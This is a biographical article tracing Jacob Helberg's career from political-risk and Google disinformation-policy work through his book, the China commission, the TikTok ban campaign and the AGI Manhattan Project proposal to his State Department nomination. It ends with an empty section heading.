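# Jacob Helberg: career from Google policy work to Under Secretary of State

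## Education, GeoQuant, Google and The Wires of War (to 2022)

Jacob Helberg is an American technology policy adviser, author and investor who serves as Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, the senior economic post in the US State Department. The Milken Institute biography *Jacob Helberg* lists him as the 22nd person to hold the post. Before entering government, he worked at a political risk start-up and at Google, advised a Stanford programme and two Washington think tanks, and wrote a book on the technological rivalry between democracies and autocracies.

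### Education and GeoQuant

Helberg graduated magna cum laude from George Washington University with a bachelor's degree in international affairs, according to the university's undated biography, *Jacob Helberg*. In 2020 he earned a master's in cybersecurity risk and strategy from New York University. NYU, in *Jacob Helberg (MS CRS ’20) publishes new book* (2021), describes the course as a joint programme of its law school and its Tandon engineering school. Datta, reviewing his book in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (*The 'Gray War' combat zone*), credited him with an "engineering background", and the master's is the nearest thing to one in his record.

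Before joining Google, Helberg worked at GeoQuant, a company that sold political risk scores to investors. Political risk is the chance that an election, a war, a change in the law or unrest will damage an investment. Mark Rosenberg, GeoQuant's co-founder and chief executive, told GARP that people had long thought such risk too idiosyncratic to measure (*In geopolitical risk management, a chance for AI, alternative data and predictive analytics to shine*). The firm started in San Francisco in 2016 with the aim of measuring it. Its software collected data, news and social media posts from the web, and machine-learning algorithms turned them into frequently updated scores. Political scientists and country experts then refined the results, according to Startupim's *GeoQuant Technologies Overview*.

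The reinsurer Swiss Re invested in GeoQuant through its venture capital arm, and Fitch Ventures led a funding round in 2019. Fitch Group, the parent of the credit rating agency, bought the company in June 2022, as Flashes & Flames reported in *Fitch buys GeoQuant* (2022).

Accounts of Helberg's role in founding GeoQuant differ slightly. George Washington University calls him a co-founder, while the Milken Institute and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission), the advisory body to Congress on which he later sat, call him a member of the founding team. The second description is safer because it is true on either account. He cannot have stayed long after the launch, because he joined Google the same year.

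### Google, 2016 to 2020

At Google, Helberg worked on product policy, the written rules on what a company's products may show. Jewish Insider (2024) described the job as work on election integrity and misinformation. According to Axios in *Book: The hidden U.S.-China technology war* (2021), he had only recently arrived when Google learned that a Russian state-backed group was using its accounts to spread disinformation and influence American politics.

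According to George Washington University, which gives the fullest list of his duties, Helberg developed policies to protect Google's news products against disinformation. He also worked on foreign interference, which covers covert efforts by one state to sway another's politics, for example through fake accounts or news sites. The university says he wrote Google's company-wide policy strategy on foreign interference and helped lead internal investigations into coordinated state-sponsored activity.

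Helberg also did work that had little to do with geopolitics, on protections for people who wanted Google to remove certain results from Search. Some were victims of synthetic pornography, fake sexual images made of them without their consent. Others were victims of doxing, the publication of a person's private details to expose or harass them. Removing a result from Search leaves the page online, but far fewer people will find it.

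Google's help page on fake pornography lists three conditions for removal: the person is identifiable, the image is fake and shows them nude or in a sexual situation, and it was distributed without their consent. Since 2018, Google has also let people request the removal of pages about them on sites that demand payment to take material down. It ranks such sites lower too, as it explained in *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment*. Google introduced the 2018 rule while Helberg worked there. A wider rule on doxing, which Justia mentions in *Google's latest search algorithm update targets explicit deepfakes*, came in 2022, two years after he left.

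### The 2019 white paper

The best public account of how Google handled disinformation in those years is *How Google Fights Disinformation*, a February 2019 white paper. The company presented it at the Munich Security Conference, as CDRinfo reported in *Google Outlines How It Tackles Disinformation*. Google published it under the company's name, and Helberg's biographies do not list it among his work. The paper is evidence of the system he worked in, but not of how much of that system he designed.

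Google (2019) defined disinformation as a deliberate effort to deceive people using the speed and scale of the open web. The company admitted that neither people nor software can reliably tell whether a claim about current events is true or what its author intended, especially across hundreds of billions of pages. So Google wrote rules against conduct it could observe. Its example was a news site that claims to report from Bordeaux while its account activity points to New Jersey. Google can conclude that the site's operator is misleading readers without checking any of the articles.

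Google did most of the work through search ranking, which ordered pages by signals that tend to correlate with expertise and trustworthiness. The best known is PageRank, which treats links from other websites as a sign of authority. Google gave such signals more weight in searches about health, money, safety or civic life, and during a breaking crisis it prioritized authoritative sources over the newest ones. Misleading pages usually stayed in the index but ranked lower. Google also added context for readers, such as labels on fact-checking articles and a "Full Coverage" view that showed every user the same range of reports on a story.

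Google had stricter rules for News than for Search. It removed pages from Search only in narrow circumstances, such as a legal order or a breach of its guidelines for site owners. It barred sites from News if they impersonated someone, hid their ownership or main purpose, or took part in coordinated activity to mislead users, including by concealing their country of origin or aiming material at another country under false pretences. When a user report or suspicious account activity pointed to a breach, Google's Trust and Safety team investigated and could act against the site and any others working with it.

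These News rules are the part of the paper closest to the job described in Helberg's biographies, since they cover both news products and foreign interference. They suggest that such a job involved, day to day, defining what counts as a hidden owner or a false pretence clearly enough for another team to apply the definitions thousands of times.

It is hard to judge how well these efforts worked. Google reported that it had acted on 90,000 user reports of search spam in 2017, but much spam is unrelated to disinformation. The company also conceded that the effectiveness of disinformation campaigns is difficult to measure, and that its responses risked harming people who spread falsehoods in good faith.

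### How senior he was

Helberg's biographies describe his Google job more broadly than he did in his book. His publisher, Simon & Schuster, states that he "led" the company's global internal product policy efforts against disinformation and foreign interference. The China commission calls him Google's "global lead" for the work on foreign interference. In the book, as Axios quotes it, he called himself "global lead for news policy".

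Later versions describe his role as Search rather than news. The Milken Institute describes him as global lead for Search policy. Meridian's *The Honorable Jacob Helberg*, written for a diplomacy summit, calls him global lead for "the Google Search bar", the company's largest product. Read literally, that would put him in charge of Search, which no other account supports. Most likely, someone dropped the word "policy".

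A critical Forbes profile (2024) instead placed him in a "mid-level role on Google's news policy team" and wrote of inconsistencies and odd claims in his background, though the video version names none from his Google years. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to his later politics, describes his role more mildly than either side, writing that he "advised the company on global policies and standards".

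There is little independent evidence of Helberg's rank at Google. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called him a Google senior manager, but may have relied on the book's jacket. According to an executive profile in *Biographies and headshots*, Kristie Canegallo became Google's vice-president for Trust and Safety in March 2018. Her department enforced the News rules, so at least one executive of much higher rank oversaw enforcement for about half of Helberg's time at Google. It is unclear from the profile whether he reported to her. A statement from Google would be better evidence of his grade, but the biographies cite none.

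Both descriptions may well be right. A "global lead" at a large company can be responsible for one subject in every country but have few staff and several layers of management above. If Helberg's title meant this, he led Google's policy on news, and perhaps on foreign interference, while holding a middling rank. The record does not support any suggestion that he ran Google's whole response to disinformation, which involved the ranking engineers, Trust and Safety, YouTube, the advertising business and the security teams that hunted for state-backed accounts.

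Helberg has not always emphasized his job at Google. In his opening statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025), he cited his experience in the technology industry "as an investor, advisor, author, and cofounder" of his forum for executives and lawmakers, but did not mention Google.

### Stanford, CSIS and Brookings

After Google, Helberg became a senior adviser at what most of his biographies call the Stanford University Center on Geopolitics and Technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Jacob Helberg* and the Milken Institute use "Program" instead of "Center". Helberg was almost certainly at the very similarly named programme that Stanford University describes in *Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, although that description does not mention him. Brookings, in *Andrew Grotto*, names Grotto as the programme's director and places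 him at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center.

The programme studied how AI, quantum computing and connected devices change warfare and statecraft, and how governments and companies handle the risks. It also oversaw the cyber policy specialisation in a Stanford master's degree and offered short "boot camps" to congressional staff and journalists.

Little evidence shows what Helberg did at Stanford. The China commission lists him as an adviser there until 2022, and he discussed his book at a Stanford event on 27 October 2021, which the university advertised as *BOOK TALK* (2021). His biographies mention no teaching or research papers from his time there. The post seems to have been an affiliation that gave him a base while he wrote.

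He was also an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and co-chaired a China group at the Brookings Institution, both Washington think tanks. George Washington University calls the Brookings group the China Strategy Initiative, while the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls it the China Strategy Working Group in *Jacob Helberg*. The group was meant to support research into China's intentions and foreign policy, and into long-term American strategy. CNAS later made him an adjunct fellow too, and lists him as co-chair of a second working group, on France, the United States and China. He had already published an article in January 2021 in favour of a US-French alliance built on technology.

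Forbes argued that the book got him from Google into think-tank jobs and then onto the China commission, but the dates only partly support this. The Carnegie Endowment's biography lists his Stanford and CSIS posts while calling the book "forthcoming", so its publication cannot have helped him get them, though a book contract may have. He joined the commission after the book came out.

### The argument of The Wires of War

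Avid Reader Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published *The Wires of War: Technology and the Global Struggle for Power* on 12 October 2021. In a summary of the book recorded for the Next Big Idea Club, Helberg argues that the leading economies depend on one another so heavily that open war between the great powers would be too damaging for each of them. He says they compete instead in the ambiguous space between war and peace. He calls this the Gray War, a struggle between "U.S.-led democracies and China-led autocracies" fought mainly through technology.

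Helberg borrows from the international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau the point that a very destructive weapon is hard to use. A state with only large nuclear bombs can threaten annihilation but do very little else. Ordinary commercial technology, such as AI, drones and 5G mobile networks, does less damage, and a victim often cannot prove who was behind an attack, so the attacker can deny it and avoid retaliation. Governments can therefore use such tools every day. Helberg calls this the "usability-destructiveness paradox".

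He then divides the struggle into two fronts. The "front-end" contest is over the software that shapes what people see on their screens, such as news, search results, apps and social media. Russia started it, and China and Iran joined in. Helberg argues that censorship has changed form, since a government that cannot block an article in another country can still push it down the page. It may do this by "firehosing", or publishing so much on a topic that everything else is buried. It may also use "information laundering", which means publishing a fringe story and boosting it artificially until mainstream outlets and ordinary users pick it up. The book's main example is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread fake news during the 2016 US presidential election.

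This resembles the world described in the 2019 white paper. If influence depends on rank, a search company's rules for ranking results and for deciding who may appear in its news products become part of a country's defences.

The "back-end" contest is over hardware: phones, satellites, fibre-optic cables and 5G equipment. The main rival is China, and Helberg considers this front the more dangerous. His example is KPN, a large Dutch telecommunications company that used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. KPN commissioned a risk assessment in 2010, which became public only years later. By Helberg's account, it showed that Huawei could have unrestricted access to everything that ran over the network, including the conversations and telephone numbers of political leaders and intelligence officers.

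From this he concludes that sovereignty has changed, because a government that controls another country's network can read, block or alter its traffic without sending soldiers. The KPN case supports the first half of this claim better than the second. It concerns what Huawei was able to do, and Helberg's summary offers no evidence that the company listened in or that Beijing asked it to. He would presumably reply that a state should not have to wait for proof, since such access is hard to detect and the equipment is slow to replace.

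Finally, Helberg argues that if rivals can use supply chains as weapons, a country that no longer makes its own equipment has, in his phrase, disarmed. He recounts a 2011 dinner at which President Barack Obama asked Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States, and Jobs answered that those jobs were not coming back. Helberg thinks policymakers accepted that answer for a generation and could no longer safely do so.

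### His remedies

In an interview for NYU's *Student Profile*, Helberg set out his central proposal that Washington should not allow the Chinese Communist Party to control critical digital infrastructure, in whole or in part. He counted information and communications companies as infrastructure. Federal agencies would decide case by case which companies met the test, and the courts could review their decisions. He argued that this would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, because any company able to threaten national security would almost by definition be large.

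That last inference is questionable, because Helberg himself says the danger in the back end comes from who makes the equipment, and a small supplier can make a vital part.

The Kirkus review of *The Wires of War* lists Helberg's other remedies, including a Western alternative to Chinese 5G, much more technical aid to developing countries, cyber sanctions and an overhaul of science and engineering education. Helberg also wanted democracies to form a compact against authoritarian aggression. In a review of the book, the blogger Macabe describes the compact as a bloc of countries whose internet infrastructure would be free of authoritarian influence.

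Helberg thought none of it would work unless Silicon Valley and Washington learned to cooperate. He told NYU that China has "civil-military fusion" while "we have civil-military confusion". He partly blamed differences in culture and age, with the median senator at 63 and the median Google employee at 31. He also said that privacy law limits what companies can pass to the government and that antitrust law discourages them from sharing information with one another. He had more hope for government procurement, because a large public order can bring a new technology to market faster. Helberg opposed breaking up the big technology companies because he thought it would weaken national security.

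### Reception

The publisher gathered endorsements for *The Wires of War* from politicians in both parties, including former President Bill Clinton, Democratic senator Cory Booker and Republican congressman Michael McCaul. These endorsements show how little partisan resistance the book's view of China met in 2021, though they are weak evidence of its quality.

Reviews were more divided. Kirkus Reviews found the evidence "unnervingly convincing". In its 2021 review, Publishers Weekly called *The Wires of War* an informative and often harrowing wake-up call and endorsed the democratic compact, but was less persuaded by the case against breaking up Big Tech. It also highlighted Helberg's allegation that the Chinese owner of TikTok, later the target of his best-known campaign, had helped to repress the Uyghurs. Helberg also cited researchers who believed the app collected an abnormal amount of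 data.

Two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Datta wrote that the predictions looked prescient. Cyberattacks had preceded Russian military action in both Georgia and Ukraine, which gives this view some support. But the invasion was a conventional war over territory, and the book's main thesis is about how states compete without such a war.

The harshest review came from Joseph C. Sternberg in the Wall Street Journal, and Literary Hub's page on *The Wires of War* classes it as a pan. In the extracts on Book Marks, Sternberg found the account comprehensive but often jumbled, with little new in it. What irritated him most was Helberg's "caginess" about what Google and its peers knew of hostile activity and what they were doing about it. Without that information, he wrote, the recommendations came down to "trust us elites more". This is a serious objection, because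 the publisher sold the book on Helberg's inside knowledge. A franker account might also have answered later questions about what he did at Google.

Sternberg also complained that Helberg looked only at enemies abroad and ignored the harm Americans do to themselves. This is not quite fair, because Helberg also wrote about "domestic disinformation". In a passage that California Insider quotes in *Tech insider explains why some in Silicon Valley are turning to Trump* (2024), he described millions of Americans, "egged on by Trump", indulging in "unwarranted conspiracy theories" about the 2020 election. By 2024, however, he was backing Trump and saying that the platforms censored too much.

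## The China commission, Palantir and the Hill and Valley Forum (2022 to 2024)

*The Wires of War* argued that Washington and Silicon Valley had to work together against China. Over the next three years, Helberg tried to bring this about by joining a congressional commission, advising the head of a defence contractor and running a forum where technology investors met lawmakers. He held all three roles at once for more than a year, which helped his campaigns but was also his critics' main complaint.

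### A seat on the commission

Congress created the China commission in October 2000 to study what trade and investment with China mean for national security. Under its charter, the two party leaders in each chamber each choose three of its 12 members. Members need expertise in national security and US-China relations. They serve renewable terms of about two years, hold security clearances and have one vote each.

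The commission must send Congress a report by 1 December each year, in public and classified versions. To prepare it, members can hold hearings, take testimony and request information from the Pentagon and the CIA. The commission also gives congressional offices confidential technical help with legislation, according to its *About Us* page. Congress does not have to follow its recommendations.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, formally appointed Helberg to the commission "on behalf of the Speaker" in a letter of 27 January 2023, citing an earlier agreement and the change in Congress (Congressional Record, 2023). The commission's biography of Helberg says that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy appointed him in 2022, which cannot be quite right because McCarthy led the House minority that year and became Speaker only in January 2023.

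The most likely explanation is that the seat belonged to the minority leader, an office that had just passed from Republicans to Democrats, and that the parties agreed to let McCarthy fill it anyway. McCarthy may well have picked Helberg in 2022, but Helberg's service began in 2023. The commission's list of *Former Commission Members* includes him in the 2023 and 2024 report cycles but not in 2022. His term expired on 31 December 2024.

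McCarthy already knew Helberg's work. Helberg told the Washington Post that McCarthy had displayed *The Wires of War* on his wall and passed it around among House Republicans. The Daily Herald reprinted the article under the headline *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*.

### Adviser to Palantir's chief executive

In August 2023, Helberg became a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, according to the NonZero Newsletter. Palantir, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 2003, sells data analysis and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies.

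Helberg's biography for the DLD conference, a technology gathering in Munich, describes the job as leading efforts to explore national security trends, changes in global security and emerging technology policy. It doesn't mention sales or contracts, so this seems to have been a policy job. He was also a fellow of the Palantir Foundation, the company's non-profit affiliate, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). In the foundation's journal, The Republic, he argued that federal law should override state laws on AI. He also criticized SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made large developers test their models for safety.

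### From a private dinner to a public conference

The Hill and Valley Forum began as a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row in 2022. The Post reported that Helberg invited about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers, to introduce the lawmakers to the few Silicon Valley companies that wanted to sell defence technology to the government. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, had invested in many of these companies, including the weapons maker Anduril. Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, was then a partner at Founders Fund.

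Some accounts date the forum to 2023 instead, probably because it got its name that year. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance*, reported that the group was "calling itself the Hill & Valley Forum" and expected about 200 people at its next dinner. The dinner was held the night before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress. *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (Bloomberg News, 2023) reports that Thiel gave a short speech comparing the app to homelessness, "a really obvious problem".

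Helberg cohosted the forum with two other investors, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett, as Newcomer reported in *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus*. Asparouhov is a partner at Founders Fund and founded Varda Space Industries, and Garrett works at 137 Ventures, according to the page for *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*. Both firms helped pay for the 2023 dinner. The Journal named Helberg as the third funder, while Bloomberg named the firm Caffeine Capital. Bloomberg also reported that some members of the group had financial interests in TikTok's competitors and in AI start-ups.

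The forum held its first public event on 1 May 2024, a day of talks followed by a private dinner. More than 100 technology executives and investors were due to attend, including Karp and Roelof Botha of Sequoia Capital, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2024). The senators on the programme included the Democrats Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Cory Booker, and the Republicans John Thune and Todd Young. One session was on "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor". Donald Trump, then running for president, closed the event with a video message.

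By then the group's members were seeking federal grants and contracts for AI, a US-based supply chain for chips and other AI hardware, and less trade with China. The Post, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that Helberg and his associates were also preparing an executive order that would undo the Biden administration's AI rules if Trump became president. Helberg declined to comment on the plan.

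Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Post that the group talked about existential dangers when it really wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products" and otherwise stay out of the way. Helberg called this kind of criticism "unhealthy" and replied that companies had also profited from making weapons in the Second World War, and that the country had gained even more. The comparison supports his case only if the threats are comparable, which his critics doubt.

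The forum kept growing after Helberg's term on the commission ended. The 2025 event was the largest yet, according to Newcomer, and its headliners included Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A photograph in Munis (2026), *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, shows House Speaker Mike Johnson giving the keynote in March 2026.

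### The case against TikTok

Helberg's biggest campaign was for the April 2024 law that barred TikTok from US app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. He made his fullest case for the law to the journalist David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*.

He based his argument on a 2017 Chinese law that obliges the country's organisations and citizens to help the state's intelligence work and keep that help secret. He argued that ByteDance staff in China could therefore hand over American data without telling TikTok's office in Los Angeles, so that office could not guarantee that they wouldn't. He also argued that a company subject to both Chinese and American law cannot obey both when they conflict.

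He then argued that TikTok's assurances had already failed. Its chief executive had testified that Americans' data was stored on American servers under American management. Reporting later showed that the company stored data on some US-based TikTok celebrities in China, and TikTok replied that this was a different category of data. A former employee, Evan Turner, said he had sent ByteDance workers in Beijing spreadsheets with the names, email addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of US users.

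Helberg's other argument against TikTok concerned influence, and repeated a point from his book about the power to rank content. He said people on Instagram or Facebook mostly see posts from accounts they follow. TikTok's algorithm chooses for them, so whoever controls it has something like an editor's power over what 170 million Americans watch. He cited statistical research by the Network Contagion Research Institute, a think tank, which found that the app's content matched Chinese censorship and propaganda rules. He added that the United States already limits foreign ownership of traditional media without waiting for a foreign owner to abuse it.

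Remnick objected that Helberg was asking Congress to act on a scenario he could only "imagine". ByteDance has repeatedly denied doing the Chinese government's bidding. The strongest evidence, if it exists, was in classified briefings that the public could not check. The Post called Helberg's warnings "largely undocumented". The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* described the threat to national security as "entirely hypothetical".

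That last description goes too far. Emily Baker-White, a Forbes journalist who had reported on leaks from inside the company, told Marketplace, in *"Every Screen on the Planet" dissects the fraught geopolitical conflict over TikTok*, that ByteDance staff, some of them in China, had pulled data from her TikTok app to see whether she had been near any of its employees. Staff in China could therefore access an American's location and were willing to misuse it, which is much of what Helberg needed to prove. But the company was looking for a leaker, and the incident does not show that the Chinese state was involved.

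His larger claims are much weaker. He called TikTok the most potent espionage operation China had ever carried out against the United States. When Remnick asked for evidence that anyone had intended it as espionage, Helberg cited the size of its audience. A large audience makes an app useful to a spy agency, but it doesn't show that one is using it. The case for the law did not depend on this claim, because a preventive rule on ownership requires only a serious risk that is hard to detect, and he had a respectable argument that TikTok posed one.

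### How he lobbied, and what the law achieved

Helberg said he had spoken to more than 100 members of Congress about TikTok. He said that for over a year he accepted every speaking engagement and television invitation, flew to Washington three times a week and invited lawmakers to his home in Miami. In April 2024, he and the investor Vinod Khosla signed a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that called the app a Chinese "weapon of war". He also arranged a visit to Silicon Valley for Speaker Johnson that month, according to the Revolving Door Project.

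How many votes Helberg changed is hard to tell. The Post credited his group with helping to draft and promote the law, and Remnick introduced him as someone who had worked behind the scenes to get it passed. But the Justice Department was also giving members classified briefings, and about 80% of the House voted for the bill, a majority that probably did not depend on one lobbyist. His contribution may have been greater in Silicon Valley, where investors had fought Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 but few defended the app four years later.

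Helberg told Remnick that the law would survive in court, and that if ByteDance did not sell in time, "it will be banned". The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the White House negotiated a deal.

In autumn 2025, Baker-White described terms under which ByteDance would keep control of the recommendation algorithm and license it to a new American company. She thought nobody could judge the arrangement without seeing the licence. The deal closed in January 2026. A joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took over the US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

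The deal is a partial success at best by Helberg's own argument. He had said the danger lay in who could see the data and who chose the videos. The deal changes who owns the app, but the software that selects the videos still comes from ByteDance.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, contained 32 recommendations, ten of which the members marked as most important. The first of the ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

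The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that Congress have the defence secretary give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. The commission defined AGI first as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and then as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different targets, and the recommendation does not specify which one the programme would have to reach.

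Helberg defended the idea in Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. "China is racing towards AGI," he said, adding that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He suggested that one way the government could help was to speed up permits for data centres, since energy was a bottleneck in training large models.

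The proposal appears to have come from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, although Reuters quoted Helberg. Kuiken described to Axios (2025) what he told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". All 12 members, including Helberg, voted for the report. Helberg promoted the recommendation afterwards, but there is no good evidence that he drafted it.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI, noted that Helberg was a close friend of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and that the commission's wording resembled OpenAI's own messages. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to New Yorker reporting cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. The resemblance is suggestive,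 but it does not show that Altman was involved in writing the commission's text, and Kuiken's account explains the wording more simply.

### Objections to the race

Critics quickly noticed how little support the report gave its leading proposal. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Transformer, found that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in its roughly 800 pages and that the commission never justified the policy. This criticism is damaging because the commission's only real influence comes from its research. The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal's premise, arguing that China did not seem to be racing towards AGI.

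Evidence published since then mostly supports Lovely on what the Chinese government was planning. Transformer reported in 2026 that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan released that March, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also had not moved to centralize computing power, as a state-led AGI project would probably require. Some Chinese company heads, including DeepSeek's, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

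Kuiken answered that Washington should expect to be surprised. He pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled American observers in January 2025, and told an audience that May, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek is good evidence that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans thought, but much weaker evidence for Helberg's assertion that the Chinese state had decided to race.

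Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, objected to the race to build AGI, regardless of who was in it. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called it "a suicide race". When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of such systems, he agreed there were risks "along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That reply works only if whoever builds AGI first can control it, which Tegmark doubts.

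Others shared the commission's ambition but objected to using the Manhattan Project as the model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed copying the Apollo space programme instead. They wrote that both projects cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, but that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with a single use in view, while Apollo was public and civilian. They argued that secrecy would make AI lose the public's trust, and that competing over power plants and data centres would favour China. They also wanted heavy spending on safety research, which is not among the commission's specific measures.

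The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan concentrated on removing regulation, speeding up infrastructure projects and getting other countries to use American technology. Some administration officials doubted that AGI was close. The plan's faster approvals for infrastructure resemble what Helberg suggested to Reuters, but the plan was not the crash programme the commission had asked for.

### Was advising Palantir a conflict of interest?

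In March 2024, shortly after the House passed the TikTok bill, The Intercept asked whether Helberg's role as a Palantir adviser conflicted with his seat on the commission. Experts told it they saw no apparent legal conflict that would keep him off the commission. But Bill Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called it "a clear conflict-of-interest" for a Palantir adviser to make sensitive recommendations on China. Palantir had a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief operating officer had told investors that the company had China in mind as it expanded in the western Pacific.

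Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said such arrangements were common in Washington, but that Helberg should make clear whether he was speaking as an adviser to Karp or to Congress. Helberg did not do so consistently. His commission biography opened with the Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at a February 2024 hearing where he called TikTok "a scourge".

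Helberg told Remnick that Palantir had no part in the TikTok campaign and would gain nothing from it, and that he had been working on the issue since 2020. He had published his book, joined the commission and begun lobbying against the app before Palantir hired him, so the job did not create his views. A sincere official can still have a conflict of interest, but on TikTok the conflict looks fairly remote, since Palantir does not run a social network and could benefit only if relations with China worsened generally.

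The AGI recommendation, which came eight months after The Intercept's article, is a harder case. Under it, Congress would fund contracts with AI companies, and Palantir sells AI to the government. Helberg voted for the full report and promoted this part of it to Reuters, which identified him as Karp's adviser. He disclosed Palantir stock worth between $100,001 and $250,000 in a 2025 filing, according to the Revolving Door Project, but the filing does not show what he held on the day of the vote.

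Critics who concentrated on Palantir had a fair complaint about disclosure, but the connection to OpenAI may have been more awkward. A programme to build AGI would more naturally have paid the companies that train the largest models, such as OpenAI. Khosla's venture firm, where Rabois is now a managing director, was an investor in OpenAI.

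## From Democratic donor to confirmed official (2024 to 2025)

Helberg switched parties while he was asking both Democrats and Republicans to act on TikTok. He had raised money for Democrats in 2020, but in the 2024 election cycle he gave almost $2 million to groups supporting Donald Trump. In December 2024, Trump chose him for the State Department.

### Donations

In 2014 Helberg consulted on Richard Bloom's campaign for the California State Assembly, according to the Revolving Door Project. In the 2020 election cycle he was a "bundler" for Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign, collecting donations from other people. He then gave to Joe Biden and scores of other Democratic candidates. Forbes, using federal campaign-finance records, put his donations to Democrats in that cycle at $1.5 million.

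Helberg's support for Trump became widely known in May 2024, when the Washington Post reported a $1 million donation, but it began months earlier. The Revolving Door Project found that he paid $100,000 in February to attend a gathering of Trump donors at Mar-a-Lago, and that he met Trump alone at Trump Tower two months later. In April he and his husband, Keith Rabois, hosted a fundraiser in Miami for JD Vance, then a senator. That summer Helberg became co-chair of a club for young professionals backing Trump.

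According to the same group's list, he gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, and $844,600 to the Trump 47 Committee, which raised money jointly for the campaign and the Republican Party. His consulting firm, Outbuild, gave MAGA Inc. another $100,000. The list also includes $11,600 to a second joint committee and gifts of $6,600 and $5,000 to two other Trump committees. Those last two gifts add up to $11,600, so the same money may be listed twice. Either way, the total is a little under $2 million, somewhat more than he had given Democrats four years earlier.

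Rabois was already a Republican donor. He had backed Nikki Haley over Trump for the 2024 nomination and later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

### His reasons, and a less flattering explanation

Helberg said the Democratic Party had changed more than he had. In an interview for Jewish Insider's *Top Silicon Valley donor cites anti-Israel left in his shift* (2024), he objected that the left increasingly divided the world into oppressors and oppressed. He thought the party's younger generation had become "incredibly militant" and criticized affirmative action and "wokism". He also opposed a Biden proposal to raise the capital gains tax rate to 44%.

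Israel was a large part of his case. Helberg is Jewish, and he said the protests that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 made him fear that civilization was a "thin crust". He told the Jewish news service JNS in July 2024 that Trump was "by far the most pro-Israel president in history". His reasons included the US embassy's move to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, which opened relations between Israel and several Arab states. JNS repeated the remarks in *Trump nominee for economic role is Jewish, pro-Israel author, national security adviser*.

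Helberg said his views on China now fitted better with the Republicans. He told The Epoch Times that the Obama administration had followed "a policy of managed decline". This may explain why he disliked Democratic policy, but not why he left when he did. Obama's presidency ended in 2017, and three years later Helberg gave heavily to elect Obama's vice-president, Joe Biden. Biden had also just signed the TikTok law, Helberg's main cause. Israel fits the timing better, since the Mar-a-Lago gathering came about four months after the Hamas attack.

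Some people close to Helberg thought he was positioning himself with Trump. An unnamed "Silicon Valley bigwig" in his circles told Forbes that until recently Helberg "didn't have a view on AI" and hadn't mentioned being close to Trump. "Now is the time to get noticed by Trump," the person said. Helberg told Forbes that he talked to the campaign "every other day", but he smiled and declined to say whether they had discussed a job.

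The word of one anonymous acquaintance is weak evidence of a motive. The remark about AI is also too strong, because AI was one of the technologies in Helberg's 2021 argument about the Gray War. It may be fairer if applied only to AI regulation, which he seems to have taken up publicly only as the TikTok campaign was ending. The two explanations are compatible, since a donor can mean what he says about Israel and also want a job.

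### From "domestic disinformation" to "too censorious"

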